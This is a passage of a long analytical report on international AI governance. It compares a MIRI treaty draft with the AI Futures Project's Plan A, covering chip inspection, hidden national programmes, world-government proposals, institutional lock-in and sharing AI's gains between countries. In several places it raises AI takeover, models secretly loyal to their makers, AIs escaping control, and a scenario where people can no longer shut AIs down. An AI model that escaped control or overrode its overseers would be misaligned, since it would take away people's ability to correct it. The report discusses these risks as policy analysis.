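MIRI would suppress the most dangerous AI research, while Plan A would publish nearly all AI research. Openness lets outsiders see who is breaking the rules and makes it much harder to build a model that is secretly loyal to its maker. The blog Planned Obsolescence supports openness because people could learn which developments are frightening and stop them.

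Terrorists and secret projects could read the same papers and use a new technique to make an older, freely available model much more dangerous, without needing a large data centre. Plan A tries to reduce this danger by steering companies towards bigger training runs instead of cleverer methods, since a spy can copy a method but not a data centre. This is the least convincing part of the plan because it would be hard to police. A company could present a better training method as a small improvement for its customers, and regulators in dozens of countries would have to notice the difference.

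### What inspectors would count

Both proposals depend on counting chips, which is practical because only a few companies can make the best ones. Looking for suspicious buildings would be less reliable, because developers are getting better at linking many small data centres into one.

In Plan A, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them first. Within a year, every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents, has accounted for its chips. Investigators cannot trace about 1% of sales, mostly because smugglers kept no records. Satellite images reveal about half of the missing chips, and governments offer cash and legal amnesty to people who hand in the rest. Alexander's figure is slightly less favourable, with 98.5% of existing chips traced.

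New chips would go only to registered data centres. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the centres would have inspectors from the United States, China and perhaps neutral countries such as Switzerland and Singapore. Some centres would only run existing models, and slow connections between their chips would make them very inefficient for training. Research would take place in other centres, which would log and publish everything they did. According to 80,000 Hours, the first monitoring equipment would cost a few billion dollars, and each new data centre would cost 0.1–1% more. Alexander says the technology would take a year or two to get ready.

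Scher and colleagues do not think remote checks are reliable enough, so they want inspectors to have constant physical access at first. For example, a chip could use a secret digital key to prove its approximate location, but anyone who extracted the key could fake that location. A chip's owner might also refuse to install the necessary software. Inspectors therefore have to find the chips before they can use technology to monitor them.

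Ordinary phones and laptops are less of a worry for now. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that anyone cheating would have to link 5–10% of the world's phones and computers to train one leading model. Not even China could do that secretly, although it would become easier if factories made far more of these devices.

### How large a secret project could grow

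Scher and colleagues are right that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. If 2,800 chips are 0.001% of the total, even 1% is 2.8 million. The AI Futures Project's middle estimate is that a competent Chinese programme that began diverting chips a year before the deal could hide about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, not counting any that investigators later found. If all of those chips could work together, they would pass MIRI's upper threshold in under half an hour.

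The project's answer is that a secret programme would be too slow. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much compute makes AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it ten times as fast. In other words,

research speed ∝ √compute

The project expects a secret programme to have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal, which would make its research about 5.5 times (√30) slower. The deal in the story begins about two years before superintelligence would otherwise arrive, so the remaining work would take the secret programme about 11 years.

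That agrees with the project's own estimate of more than a decade. The calculation is rough, and cheats could go faster by using published methods. The project gives a secret programme about a 10% chance of reaching expert-level AI undetected before 2040. It gives the deal about a 50% chance of dissolving or badly weakening by then, which makes this the greater danger by its estimates.

A secret programme would be more dangerous under a complete halt than under Plan A. In Plan A the legal AIs are far ahead of any hidden rival, and their owners can use them for defence. Under a halt, a hidden programme that made slow progress for twenty years might end up with the world's best AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. MIRI's proposal therefore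 requires better detection than Plan A does, and for longer.

### Compute that each side can destroy

Plan A creates a danger by letting companies build enormous numbers of data centres during the slowdown. Tom Davidson of Forethought calls this compute "dry tinder", because it could feed a much faster race if the deal collapsed. In the story, the world's compute grows more than 200-fold, from about 280 million H100-equivalents to 60 billion by 2034. By Kokotajlo's rule of thumb, research that would have taken a year before the deal would then take about 25 days.

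The plan's remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily reach them, and China builds its own in Canada. Each side might also hold switches that disable the other's new chips. If the deal fails, both lose the computing capacity they have built since it began, and few people die. The idea borrows from deterrence by sabotage, but the two sides make themselves vulnerable in advance instead of hoping that an attack will work.

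The threat becomes harder to carry out as the plan succeeds. In the story, AIs and robots do most of the work by 2035, and nearly all the world's compute is new. Destroying it would wreck both countries' economies. This gives each government a strong reason to keep the deal, but a government might also tolerate serious cheating before carrying out the threat. Published research would survive the destruction, so a new race would begin with better methods than the old one had. Kokotajlo describes the scheme as a fail-safe and thinks the plan could go ahead without it, at greater risk.

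MIRI's draft avoids the build-up by forbidding the research and large training runs that would make it dangerous. But the draft leaves existing chips in place, so a country that withdrew could quickly start racing. Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning the chips and the factories, which might force a defector to spend a decade rebuilding. They chose the milder version because they wanted people to be able to keep using current AI and thought governments were more likely to accept these terms.

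### Decay, delay and dependence on two governments

Arms control gives mixed evidence about how long a deal could last. Treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons remained in place for decades, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Alexander concludes that the parties to an AI deal should get what they need from it within a decade or two. MIRI sets no comparable deadline, although it admits that the agreement might not last as long as necessary.

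If superintelligence is delayed, people will die of diseases it might have cured. Alexander replies that Plan A would still cure cancer by about 2035, sooner than most optimists expect. His reply depends on the scenario's growth forecast, and it doesn't apply to MIRI's halt, because MIRI openly accepts losing those benefits. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI stopped improving today, it would change the world as much as the internet did over twenty years. That would be valuable, but it falls far short of abundance.

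Other countries would depend on decisions in Washington and Beijing. Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies and can examine everyone else's research, so there is no global regulator to capture. Yet Alexander describes the other members as observers who barely have a vote. If either superpower had a leader who thought the danger was imaginary, the other members could do little to save the deal. Kokotajlo hopes the two superpowers will work together as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Second World War, when their staffs planned together every day while Soviet agents spied on the atomic bomb project. Those governments had a common enemy, though, and their cooperation ended soon after they defeated it.

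Critics also fear that governments would abuse the power to track chips and question researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest narrow legal powers and joint control as safeguards. They add that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, which is a much more direct route to tyranny. This is a strong reply for anyone who expects superintelligence soon.

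To anyone who doubts that AI will be transformative, both proposals seem to sacrifice a great deal for little benefit. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted by Hamamoto, doubts that the economy could realistically grow 50% in a single year. His criticism weakens the case for the promised dividends more than the case for a deal, which depends on AI being dangerous, not on such rapid growth. Alexander concedes that if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything.

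Other readers think the scenario understates what AI can do. They doubt that hundreds of millions of AIs as good as the best human experts could work for years without escaping control or producing something smarter. The project answers that the legal AIs could not secretly do research on smarter AI, because everything in the research centres is public. This assumes that people would understand the research they saw.

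### What faster progress does to a plan dated 2029

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that all the forecasters think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development a great deal. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Plan A would pause development at about that level in 2035, after six years of inspections.

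If they are right, a deal in 2029 would come too late to work as the scenario describes. The project's confidence about secret programmes depends on the deal starting about two years before superintelligence. By the same calculation, a hidden programme would take 5.5 years instead of 11 if only one year of work remained, and less than three years if six months remained.

MIRI's draft would also become less effective. It restricts training but mostly leaves people free to run existing models, on the assumption that those models cannot do much AI research. Scher and colleagues say that once models can do much of this research, governments will also have to control how people use them, which requires far more intrusive checks.

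The plan's monitoring devices would not be ready for an earlier deal, so inspectors would have to rely on declared purchases, visits to data centres and a complete stop to new training. The agreement would also need the consent of Donald Trump, who remains president until January 2029 and has ruled out a slowdown.

Partly for these reasons, Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He told the Senate in September that leading developers spend about half their compute on AI research and should spend about 10%. By his rule of thumb, that cut would slow research to about 45% of its present speed. It would also slow Chinese companies, since they learn a great deal from American models. American regulation could begin before any treaty and would leave more time to negotiate one, but it would not stop a Chinese company from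 eventually taking the lead.

### How the proposals do on the five conditions

*People keep control of AI.* MIRI's halt would protect this condition best while it lasted, though governments and firms could still hand more and more decisions to the AI they already have. Plan A gives researchers years instead of months to prepare, but Lifland still sees a 28% chance that misaligned AI takes over. Even in the story where Plan A succeeds, people have handed over so much by about 2040 that they could no longer shut the AIs down, and elected leaders still make policy only because the AIs let them.

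*There is no major war.* Either treaty would give both superpowers less reason to fear a sudden defeat. The greatest danger would come from enforcement. MIRI's coalition might have to use force against a nuclear-armed state that refused to stop, and if Plan A collapsed, each side would start by destroying the other's most valuable property.

*No small group seizes power irreversibly.* Plan A would spread power more than any arrangement short of a treaty, because many companies in many countries would have similar AI and outsiders could inspect how they trained it. The halt would deny everyone the most dangerous tool. Neither would do much to protect people whose own government used ordinary AI to watch and control them.

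*The gains reach people in every country.* MIRI's draft offers safety to everyone but little new wealth. Plan A would create new wealth but divide it very unequally. In 2035, each American adult would receive about $1 million and people elsewhere about $9,000 on average, which the project calls a concession to political reality. The $9,000 would transform the lives of the world's poorest people, but it depends on rich countries agreeing to pay.

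*The arrangement lasts and can be corrected.* A small council could quickly raise or lower MIRI's thresholds, but the halt might need to outlast many governments in both countries. Plan A requires a little over a decade of cooperation, and its members can slow down, pause or restart a failed training run until the end. After the handover in 2040, correcting a mistake would require the AIs' consent.

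## A world authority: how it could arise and how it could fail

If the United States and China cannot agree on limits, one of them may win the race to superintelligence and become strong enough to make rules for everyone. Governments that refused global governance could then be subject to it anyway, on terms they had no part in setting. Forethought, a research organisation, examines this possibility in *AGI and World Government* (2026). It describes the note as closer to work in progress than to a finished publication, and its recommendations as weakly held.

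### How an AI project could end up governing the world

If developers have learnt to align AI, the people who build the first AGI must still decide whom it obeys, including when its written principles are unclear or somebody wants to change them. The obvious choice is to give the project's governing board final authority. The board would then control the AGI and, by default, every later system the project built.

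If an intelligence explosion followed, the project might gain a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought imagines it automating more than 99% of the economy, raising an army very quickly, disarming other powers without bloodshed and preventing anyone else from building superintelligence. This is speculative, as Forethought says. But if it happened, the project would decide what came next for everyone, including whether to publish its models or hand them to elected leaders. The board that had once decided how a product should behave would in practice be a world government, without any law or vote to authorize it.

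How likely this is depends mainly on how fast AI improves, how long the fast progress lasts and how little the project needs from outsiders. If AI research ran at ten times its present pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace. But if the burst ended after a few months, rivals could catch up before the project had turned its lead into factories and armies. And if each new generation of AI needed chips from Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands, the suppliers could demand a share of control. Forethought thinks the evidence cannot rule out a very fast, very long and very concentrated explosion in AI progress, which is a weaker claim than saying one is likely.

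The economist Bryan Caplan called it highly implausible that, given modern communications, the first country to make an AI breakthrough could keep it to itself long enough to subjugate the rest. He made the point in a footnote to "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The record so far supports him, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But people did most of the research in those years, so the pattern may not hold once AI does more of it.

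Other governments could also intervene. A company is the least likely kind of project to end up in charge, because its own government has far more force and can watch it or take it over. A government project faces no stronger force at home, but foreign powers could threaten war or withhold parts for making chips until it shared its model. An alliance of governments would be harder to stop because it would be stronger, would have fewer potential enemies outside, and might contain the entire chip supply chain. Adding countries therefore makes the project less likely to serve one ruler, but more likely to rule the world.

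A reader of the LessWrong forum version of *Thoughts on AGI and world government* doubts that any people would stay in charge. The reader argues that an AI built to resist every attempt to overthrow human rule would already have taken over. An AI that people could dismiss would be more like a guard than a ruler, but the objection is hard to answer if nobody could dismiss the AI.

### A coalition of democracies

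Forethought suggests how to set up a project that might end up with this much power. Its suggestions address only that danger, and it does not claim they are best overall.

Forethought thinks governments should lead the project, because corporate governance was not designed to control political power and has not been tested in that role. A company's AGI might obey the chief executive, who would then be close to a dictator. If it obeyed the board, the chief executive might outwit the directors or ignore them. Forethought also expects a government to take over any successful private project, probably in haste and without involving its allies. But governments face fewer checks than companies do, as Forethought concedes in a footnote to the LessWrong version, so public control could concentrate power even more.

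It would also have several democracies share control, so that if one became authoritarian, the others could resist. The footnotes include a very simple model of this. Suppose that each democracy's leader has a 20% chance of trying to turn the project into an autocracy, and that *n* countries would have to cooperate to succeed. The chance that all *n* leaders would try is

0.2^*n*

For four countries, that is 0.16%.

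The model assumes that each country's politics is independent of the others', although authoritarian movements often spread across borders. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of an authoritarian wave that raises each leader's chance to 60%, and that each leader's chance is otherwise about 15.6%, which keeps the average at 20%. The figure for four countries then rises roughly eightfold, to about 1.3%. The value of *n* also depends on who could physically seize the project. If all its data centres were in the United States, an American president might not need any accomplices, and the chance would be 20% again.

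Recent events make correlated failure easier to imagine. Forethought names the United States, Canada, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia as likely members. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that rates political systems, counts the United States and Britain among ten countries that have recently begun moving towards autocracy, according to Democracy Without Borders. In the institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), the United States also loses its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over fifty years.

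Members would agree in advance to renegotiate the arrangement after a fixed number of years, because designing a government for a world with superintelligence is very hard and AI could help them do it better later. The model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members replaced their interim agreements of 1964 with permanent ones in 1973, which reduced American control. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* treats the organisation as proof that several countries can build a strategically important technology together. But no member of Intelsat could have used satellites to conquer the others if the talks had failed, whereas members that controlled a superintelligence might be able to, and so might have no reason to renegotiate.

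Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, with more for larger countries. If every country had one vote, a Dutch citizen would have about 19 times as much voting power as an American, and the United States would probably refuse to join. If every person had one vote, a country could take control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens, or by raising children with artificial wombs and robot carers. Fixed shares would prevent that, but they would become unfair as populations changed, which is another reason to renegotiate early.

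Countries outside the project would receive large benefits and credible assurances that it would respect their sovereignty. Otherwise they might steal the model, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb the data centres. Money and medicines are easy enough to promise, but an assurance about sovereignty raises the commitment problem again. The assurance would be more credible if outsiders kept something the project needed, such as a factory in its supply chain, though they could then also obstruct the project.

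### The people left outside

The eight likely members have about 750 million people, roughly 9% of humanity. Forethought gives several arguments for leaving the rest without votes. The most practical is that the United States would not give up enough power for a global democracy, and pressing it to do so might lead it to build AGI alone.

Forethought also argues that the coalition would capture most of the benefit of sharing power. Moving from one ruler to 100 million voters takes eight tenfold increases in the number of people represented, and moving from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion takes only about one more. Forethought intends this arithmetic to show how much moral diversity each step adds, and an extra million voters probably do add fewer new moral views than the first million did. But by the same measure, replacing a dictator with a committee of ten would achieve about as much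 as giving votes to the other seven billion people. Eight rich allies may also differ less in their values than one would expect from their numbers.

The arithmetic also leaves out fairness. The girl in Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's Azerbaijani village would bear her share of the risk and have no vote. Forethought replies that most beings who matter morally would have no vote even in a global democracy, because they are animals, digital minds or people not yet born. That is true, but the difficulty of representing those beings is a poor reason to exclude people alive today, who could vote.

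Its most controversial argument is that a global democracy might be more likely to become authoritarian. It reports that 64% of people in a survey of 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the likely member states. The survey questions match those in Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024). But Pew's median across the 24 countries is 31%, with a range from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India, so the typical country is no more open to such rule than the coalition is. The 64% probably counts people rather than countries. If so, more than half of the people in favor live in India, which has about two fifths of the 24 countries' population.

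That still matters under one vote per person, because India would have great weight. But people who tell a pollster that a strong leader would be good may not want to abolish elections. When Pew Research Center asked an open question about how to improve democracy, almost nobody suggested replacing it. The share reached 1% only in Greece, Israel and Spain. The survey also left out China and asked about national governments, so it is weak evidence about how the world's people would vote on a world authority.

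Widening the coalition to every democracy would still exclude about six billion people. According to V-Dem figures quoted in beSpacific's *Democracy Report 2026*, about 74% of the world's people live in autocracies, and most of them cannot remove the governments that disqualify them. The coalition might reserve votes for them, perhaps cast by delegates whom their rulers do not choose, but somebody would have to select those delegates.

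*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* claims that its model is more inclusive and practical than one based on Intelsat. The model would open AGI development to investors from around the world, within a framework that a government sets. Foreigners could then have a stake without their governments having to join. But shares go to people with money, and Forethought's objection to control by a company's largest shareholders applies here too.

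### Union and conquest

States might also create a world government on purpose. Assadi describes voluntary and violent routes, and expects that in practice any world government would arise through a mixture of the two.

The voluntary route could be slow and undramatic. National elites already copy one another's policies, as similar laws on human cloning in very different countries show. Robin Hanson has suggested that these elites might gradually merge into one that runs the world. International bodies could also gain the power to enforce their decisions. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country that seeks a bomb, but it cannot send troops. If such bodies could impose their decisions by force, they would together amount to a world government.

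The push for a world authority could also come from a movement that does not yet exist. Within about a century of the year 600, followers of a new religion, Islam, ruled nearly all of the Middle East and North Africa. Someone in 600 asking which state might unite the region would naturally have thought of the Persian and Byzantine empires.

In 2008, Caplan thought the European Union's members had moved perhaps halfway to a regional government without any conquest, and that rival blocs might copy it and eventually merge. Britain has since left the EU. Ghassim and Pauli (2024) note in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* that scholars and officials often dismiss world government quickly. Since those are the elites who would have to cede power, a voluntary union looks unlikely before advanced AI arrives, unless a disaster changes their minds.

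Conquest becomes possible if one country's economy grows much faster than the others'. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, so its output grew about 17-fold relative to everyone else's. The same relative growth would take the United States or China from 15% to about 75%, so Assadi overstates the comparison in suggesting that a similar acceleration could take either country to, say, 95%. AI could make this happen far faster than the industrial revolution did. If one country's economy grew by 50% a year and the rest by 3%, its share would rise from 15% to 75% in about eight years and to 95% in a little over twelve.

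Wealth alone might not let one country dominate the others, because a poor country with nuclear weapons can still deter a rich one. A country that could block every nuclear missile might dominate without having a richer economy. Several countries might also speed up together, leaving the balance of power much as it was.

### Why a world government might be worse than none

Critics worry both that a world government would work badly and that it would work too well. Hanson used to worry mostly that it might decay without competitors, lead civilisation to destroy itself or forbid the settlement of space. He thought present forms of government were too incompetent to run the world for long. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says he had missed the danger of a competent world government.

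Hanson invented *futarchy*, a system in which voters or their representatives choose measurable goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. If it works as he hopes, it could govern the world well enough to last. But if its goal were to preserve itself for as long as possible while keeping people content, it might prevent any rival from arising while a contented population shrank to nothing. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he argues more generally that competition limits the damage when an incompetent government has bad goals, but a more competent one can suppress competition and pursue its goals, good or bad, much further.

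An authority with superintelligent advisers could be as competent as a futarchy without using betting markets, so the warning could be relevant even though no country runs on futarchy.

Caplan fears totalitarianism that never ends. He thinks the worst regimes of the twentieth century were fairly short-lived largely because their leaders died and less committed people replaced them. In his summary of the chapter on the blog Econlib (2005), he points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin, and that China allowed more normal lives after Mao. The real danger to those regimes came from secret sceptics inside the ruling party, so more cameras would not have helped them much. Brain scans that exposed the sceptics would have helped, as would drugs that kept Stalin alive.

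The other check on these regimes was competition from freer countries, because a regime that cut itself off fell behind them. A world government, like Bostrom's bad singleton, would have no rivals to fall behind, and its citizens would have no other country to move to. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* raises the same concern about exit and adds that voters, who already know too little about national politics, would know even less about the world's.

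Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of countries did not fall, and at 25% if it fell to one. He says these are guesses, but they show how much of his fear depends on unification. If those two cases were the only possibilities, his figures would imply about a one-in-five chance of a single world government.

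Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from tyranny better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, but he worried about what it might later become. He also warned that movements that see a grave danger and demand great sacrifices make totalitarianism more likely, which gives people who campaign against AI risks reason to be careful. But he accepted that a small chance of tyranny would be the lesser evil if humanity were doomed without drastic action.

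### How AGI could make institutions permanent

Past regimes never came close to the dominance that Caplan fears. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* says that to reach it, a regime would first have to control a large part of the world, then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. AGI might make all of this easier. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI-based institutions could pursue almost any fixed set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

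A written constitution is brief, and judges reinterpret it. An AGI that understood the founders' intentions in detail could instead answer questions about cases they never considered. Other AGIs would serve as soldiers, police and civil servants, and the authority could test them against a stored original.

Copies make this very reliable. Suppose each copy independently has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks. The chance that most copies are corrupted by the next check is about 0.03% with three copies and about 0.001% with five. Copies in distant places could also survive an earthquake or a war. But more copies do not correct a mistake that they all share.

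Finnveden and his co-authors claim only that this is technically feasible, and their argument assumes that people can align AGI. The institution would also need enough military and economic power to defeat every rival. Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objects that even a power that dominated the Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. That may be a fair objection to the claim that the institution could last forever, but it would not help anyone living under it.

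The argument makes a world authority's founding rules unusually important. People usually deal with a bad constitution by eventually amending, ignoring or overthrowing it. If AGI enforced the rules, they would have to include a power of amendment from the beginning and prevent a temporary majority from removing it.

### Limits, expiry dates and divided control

Defenders of a world authority can reply that it could govern only the most dangerous AI projects and leave taxes, schools, policing and most laws to national governments. Countries would still be free to differ, so people could compare them and move between them, which answers much of the objection from Cato and Caplan. But the limits would be hard to maintain. Caplan argues that a world environmental agency with the power to achieve its goals would end up running much of each member's economy, and an AI agency could expand in the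 same way once AI did most of the work in every industry.

Expiry dates have worked before, though not reliably. For about three centuries, Romans appointed dictators to deal with emergencies, and the dictators normally gave up power within six months. Sulla and Caesar were able to end the custom because their armies were loyal to them personally. An authority with an automated army could ignore its expiry date just as easily. A stronger version would make the authority's power lapse unless others renewed it. Buterin has proposed AI chips that stop working without weekly permission from three international bodies, and the same requirement could apply to the authority's own chips. If the authority overstayed, its members could then refuse to renew its permission instead of having to overthrow it.

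The right to leave is harder to reconcile with the authority's purpose. If a country could leave and start building superintelligence, the others would be back in a race. A workable exit right might let a country withdraw from everything except the ban on dangerous projects, or require it to give up its most advanced chips before leaving. A country that feared tyranny might not find either option much of an escape. Individuals' freedom to move abroad seems easier to protect, as long as separate countries survive.

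Divided control is meant to prevent anyone from using the authority's full power alone. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, suggests in *How to make the future better* that armed forces should buy AI from several suppliers and that several branches of government should oversee it. AI systems would have to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and even senior executives would have limited access to them. An authority could also divide control among countries, with one holding the chips, another the model and a third the keys needed to change the model's goals.

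Each additional veto makes a coup harder but also slows the response to an emergency. Suppose an emergency shutdown needs the consent of five members, and each has a 90% chance of agreeing in time. All five will agree only 59% of the time. If any three are enough, the chance rises to about 99%, but three members can also act against the other two. Stopping a project is usually easier to reverse than seizing a country, so a sensible design might let a few members stop a dangerous AI project but require nearly all of them to approve any new power for the authority.

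### Tyranny or uncontrolled competition

A world authority could do more than any other arrangement to prevent war between states, because it would control most of the weapons. It could also stop a reckless AI project anywhere and, if Assadi is right, keep competition from producing a future that almost nobody wants. Its power to tax would let it share wealth with every country, but nothing would guarantee that it did. It would be worst at preventing a seizure of power and at correcting mistakes. If it relied on AI to govern, people could also lose control gradually, as they could under a national government.

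A simple way to weigh the dangers is to suppose that an authority lowers the chance of a catastrophe from competition by *c* and raises the chance of permanent tyranny by *t*. If tyranny would be *k* times as bad as the catastrophe, the authority is worth having only when

*c* > *kt*

Caplan's figures put *t* at about 25 percentage points, compared with a world where the number of countries does not fall. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the authority would have to prevent a catastrophe at least 25% of the time. If expiry dates and divided control reduced *t* to 5 points, that threshold would fall to 5%. Someone who agrees with Caplan that endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction would use a *k* above one, which would raise the threshold.

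The comparison is too favourable to competition in one respect, because an unrestrained race could also lead to tyranny. Caplan's estimate of 0.1% is conditional on the world keeping as many countries as it has now. If the first AGI project can conquer the rest of the world, that condition fails, and the choice may be between an authority that several countries design together and one that the winner imposes.

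Comparing a world authority only with a race also makes the authority look better than it should, because states have options between the two. A verified treaty could slow a race while leaving each country its own army, courts and companies. If Lifland's estimates for the AI Futures Project are even roughly right, such a treaty would remove more than half the risk of an AI takeover that a race would bring, without giving anyone a monopoly on force. A world authority would have to improve on the treaty by enough to justify its extra dangers.

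The case for a stronger authority would grow if states signed a verified treaty but could not enforce it, or if small groups could build weapons that no defence could stop, as Bostrom fears. It would also grow if officials showed they could give up unusual powers on time, and if AI systems refused orders to help with a coup even when skilled testers tried to persuade them. The case would weaken if the founding democracies continued to slide towards autocracy, or if defenders kept up with attackers.

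Evidence about how far ahead the leading AI project is matters most for judging how urgent this is. If several projects stay close together while AI takes over AI research, none is likely to become a world government by accident, and states have time to try weaker forms of governance. A widening gap would be a reason to put the leading project under shared control quickly. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?* puts the chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years at more than one in three, and predicts that many ways of making institutions permanent will follow in quick succession. If governments wait for clear proof of a decisive lead, the leading project may therefore no longer need their consent by the time they get that proof.

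## Sharing the gains between countries

Even if states could avoid war and keep control of AI without common rules, the new wealth might reach only a few of them. The companies that earn it, the chips they use and the governments that tax them are in a small number of countries. Sharing the wealth widely might still require global governance to make those countries pay the others.

### Where the income goes

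The United States and China accounted for more than 75% of net AI-related imports in 2025, mostly chips and other equipment, according to International Monetary Fund (IMF) figures in Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists*. Taiwan and South Korea supplied almost two-thirds of the increase in computing hardware trade. A country can therefore profit from AI without leading in it, but very few have the expertise to make advanced chips.

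The IMF also found that 32 economies now produce 95% of the world's growth, down from 54 six months earlier. AI is only part of the reason; war in the Middle East has also raised energy prices. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that the countries in the worst position import energy and have little connection to the technology boom, and that many of them are poor.

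Import figures show where the equipment goes but don't show who earns the profits. Profits belong to shareholders, and the tax on them goes mainly to the country where the company is incorporated, which for the leading AI developers is the United States or China.

Suppose a Texas insurer pays a call centre in Manila $10 million a year, then replaces it with an AI service that costs $1 million a year. The AI company gets the $1 million, and the insurer's owners and customers share the $9 million saved. The American government can tax much of this and support Americans who lose their jobs. The Philippine government loses the tax that the call centre and its staff used to pay, just when the workers need help. It could tax Filipinos who buy foreign AI, but that would make AI more expensive for them and would raise nothing from the savings in Texas.

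Many low- and middle-income countries compete by offering cheap labour, and *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI could make that advantage worthless. The report, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, is the most systematic account of what rich countries might do about the problem.

### Resources, access and money

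Benefit sharing means giving other countries AI resources, access to AI systems, or the money earned from them. Each helps different people and carries different risks.

The resources needed to develop AI are compute, data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train models. Governments could jointly own a computing centre, much as European states run the particle physics laboratory CERN, or they could pay cloud companies to give computing time to developers in poorer countries. This would benefit those developers first, and other people later if the developers build products that foreign companies neglect, such as a farming advice service in Chichewa that works on a weak phone signal.

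One resource is often useless without the others. A country with chips needs engineers to use them, and by one count only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were working there in 2022. People need internet access to use AI services, but only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Sharing resources also adds the most risk, because the same chips can train a dangerous model, and having more developers near the frontier may increase the pressure to skip safety tests. Lending compute through the cloud reduces the danger because the lender can monitor its use and cut off access, but it leaves the recipient dependent on the lender's goodwill.

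Sharing access means letting people use finished AI systems. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. Companies could charge less there, as Netflix does, although customers in rich countries might disguise their location to get the lower price. Governments could also subsidise access, as donors do with vaccines. People who already have a phone, electricity and some technical skill gain the most from access.

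Wider access gives criminals and hostile states more chances to misuse AI, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it for download. A model that stays on the developer's own computers is easier to police, but if a country's hospitals and tax office run on such a model from abroad, the supplier's government can threaten to switch it off.

Money is the most flexible thing to share, because people can spend it on AI, food or anything else. Sharing it also creates much less risk of misuse than sharing chips or models. The money could come from companies, from aid budgets that grow as governments tax AI profits, or from an international fund that owns shares in AI companies. Such a fund would work a little like insurance, since its shares should gain value as AI displaces more workers.

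The main difficulty with sharing money between countries is deciding who receives it. Payments to a government may strengthen a corrupt or brutal regime, while payments directly to citizens let outsiders decide how very large sums enter a country. Payments also give recipients no say in how companies develop AI.

Dennis and colleagues would begin with the safest measures, such as internet connections and narrow AI tools for health care and farming. These would be worth having whatever happens with AGI, but they provide far less than an income people can live on without working.

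### Why a leading state might share

Some supporters of benefit sharing want poor countries to grow faster. Others want countries to have technological self-determination, the ability to build, adopt and regulate technology on their own terms. Leading states have more selfish motives, since sharing can win them customers and allies and protect their people from cyberattacks and diseases that spread from abroad. The United States already gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit so that satellites do not collide.

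These motives can conflict. A country that wants self-determination will see dependence on American AI as a drawback, whereas an American official who wants influence may see it as the purpose of the programme. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to lift the restrictions in return for concessions.

Sharing could also give states a reason to join a safety agreement and stay in it. If members receive cheap AI or a share of the profits only while they follow the rules, a state that breaks them would lose those benefits. The American programme Atoms for Peace, which promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit the spread of weapons, is a mixed precedent. The nuclear treaty that followed left a lasting inequality between the states that may have nuclear weapons and the rest, who increasingly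 resent it.

Sharing might even stop a race between leading states. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, both states raced for a prize worth 10 points. Now suppose the winner has to give the loser 3 of them:

| State's choice | Rival's choice | Without sharing | With sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 2 | 2 |
| Race | Hold back | 4.5 | 1.65 |
| Hold back | Race | −9.75 | −6.9 |
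| Race | Race | −7.75 | −7.75 |

If the winner has to share its prize, each state does better to hold back, no matter what its rival does, so the race never starts. The share is less than a third of the prize.

This works only if both states believe that the winner would pay, which brings back the commitment problem. Dennis and colleagues also cite models in which sharing technology, rather than the gains from it, makes a race worse because it brings the weaker state close enough to think it could win.

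### Shares that anyone can buy

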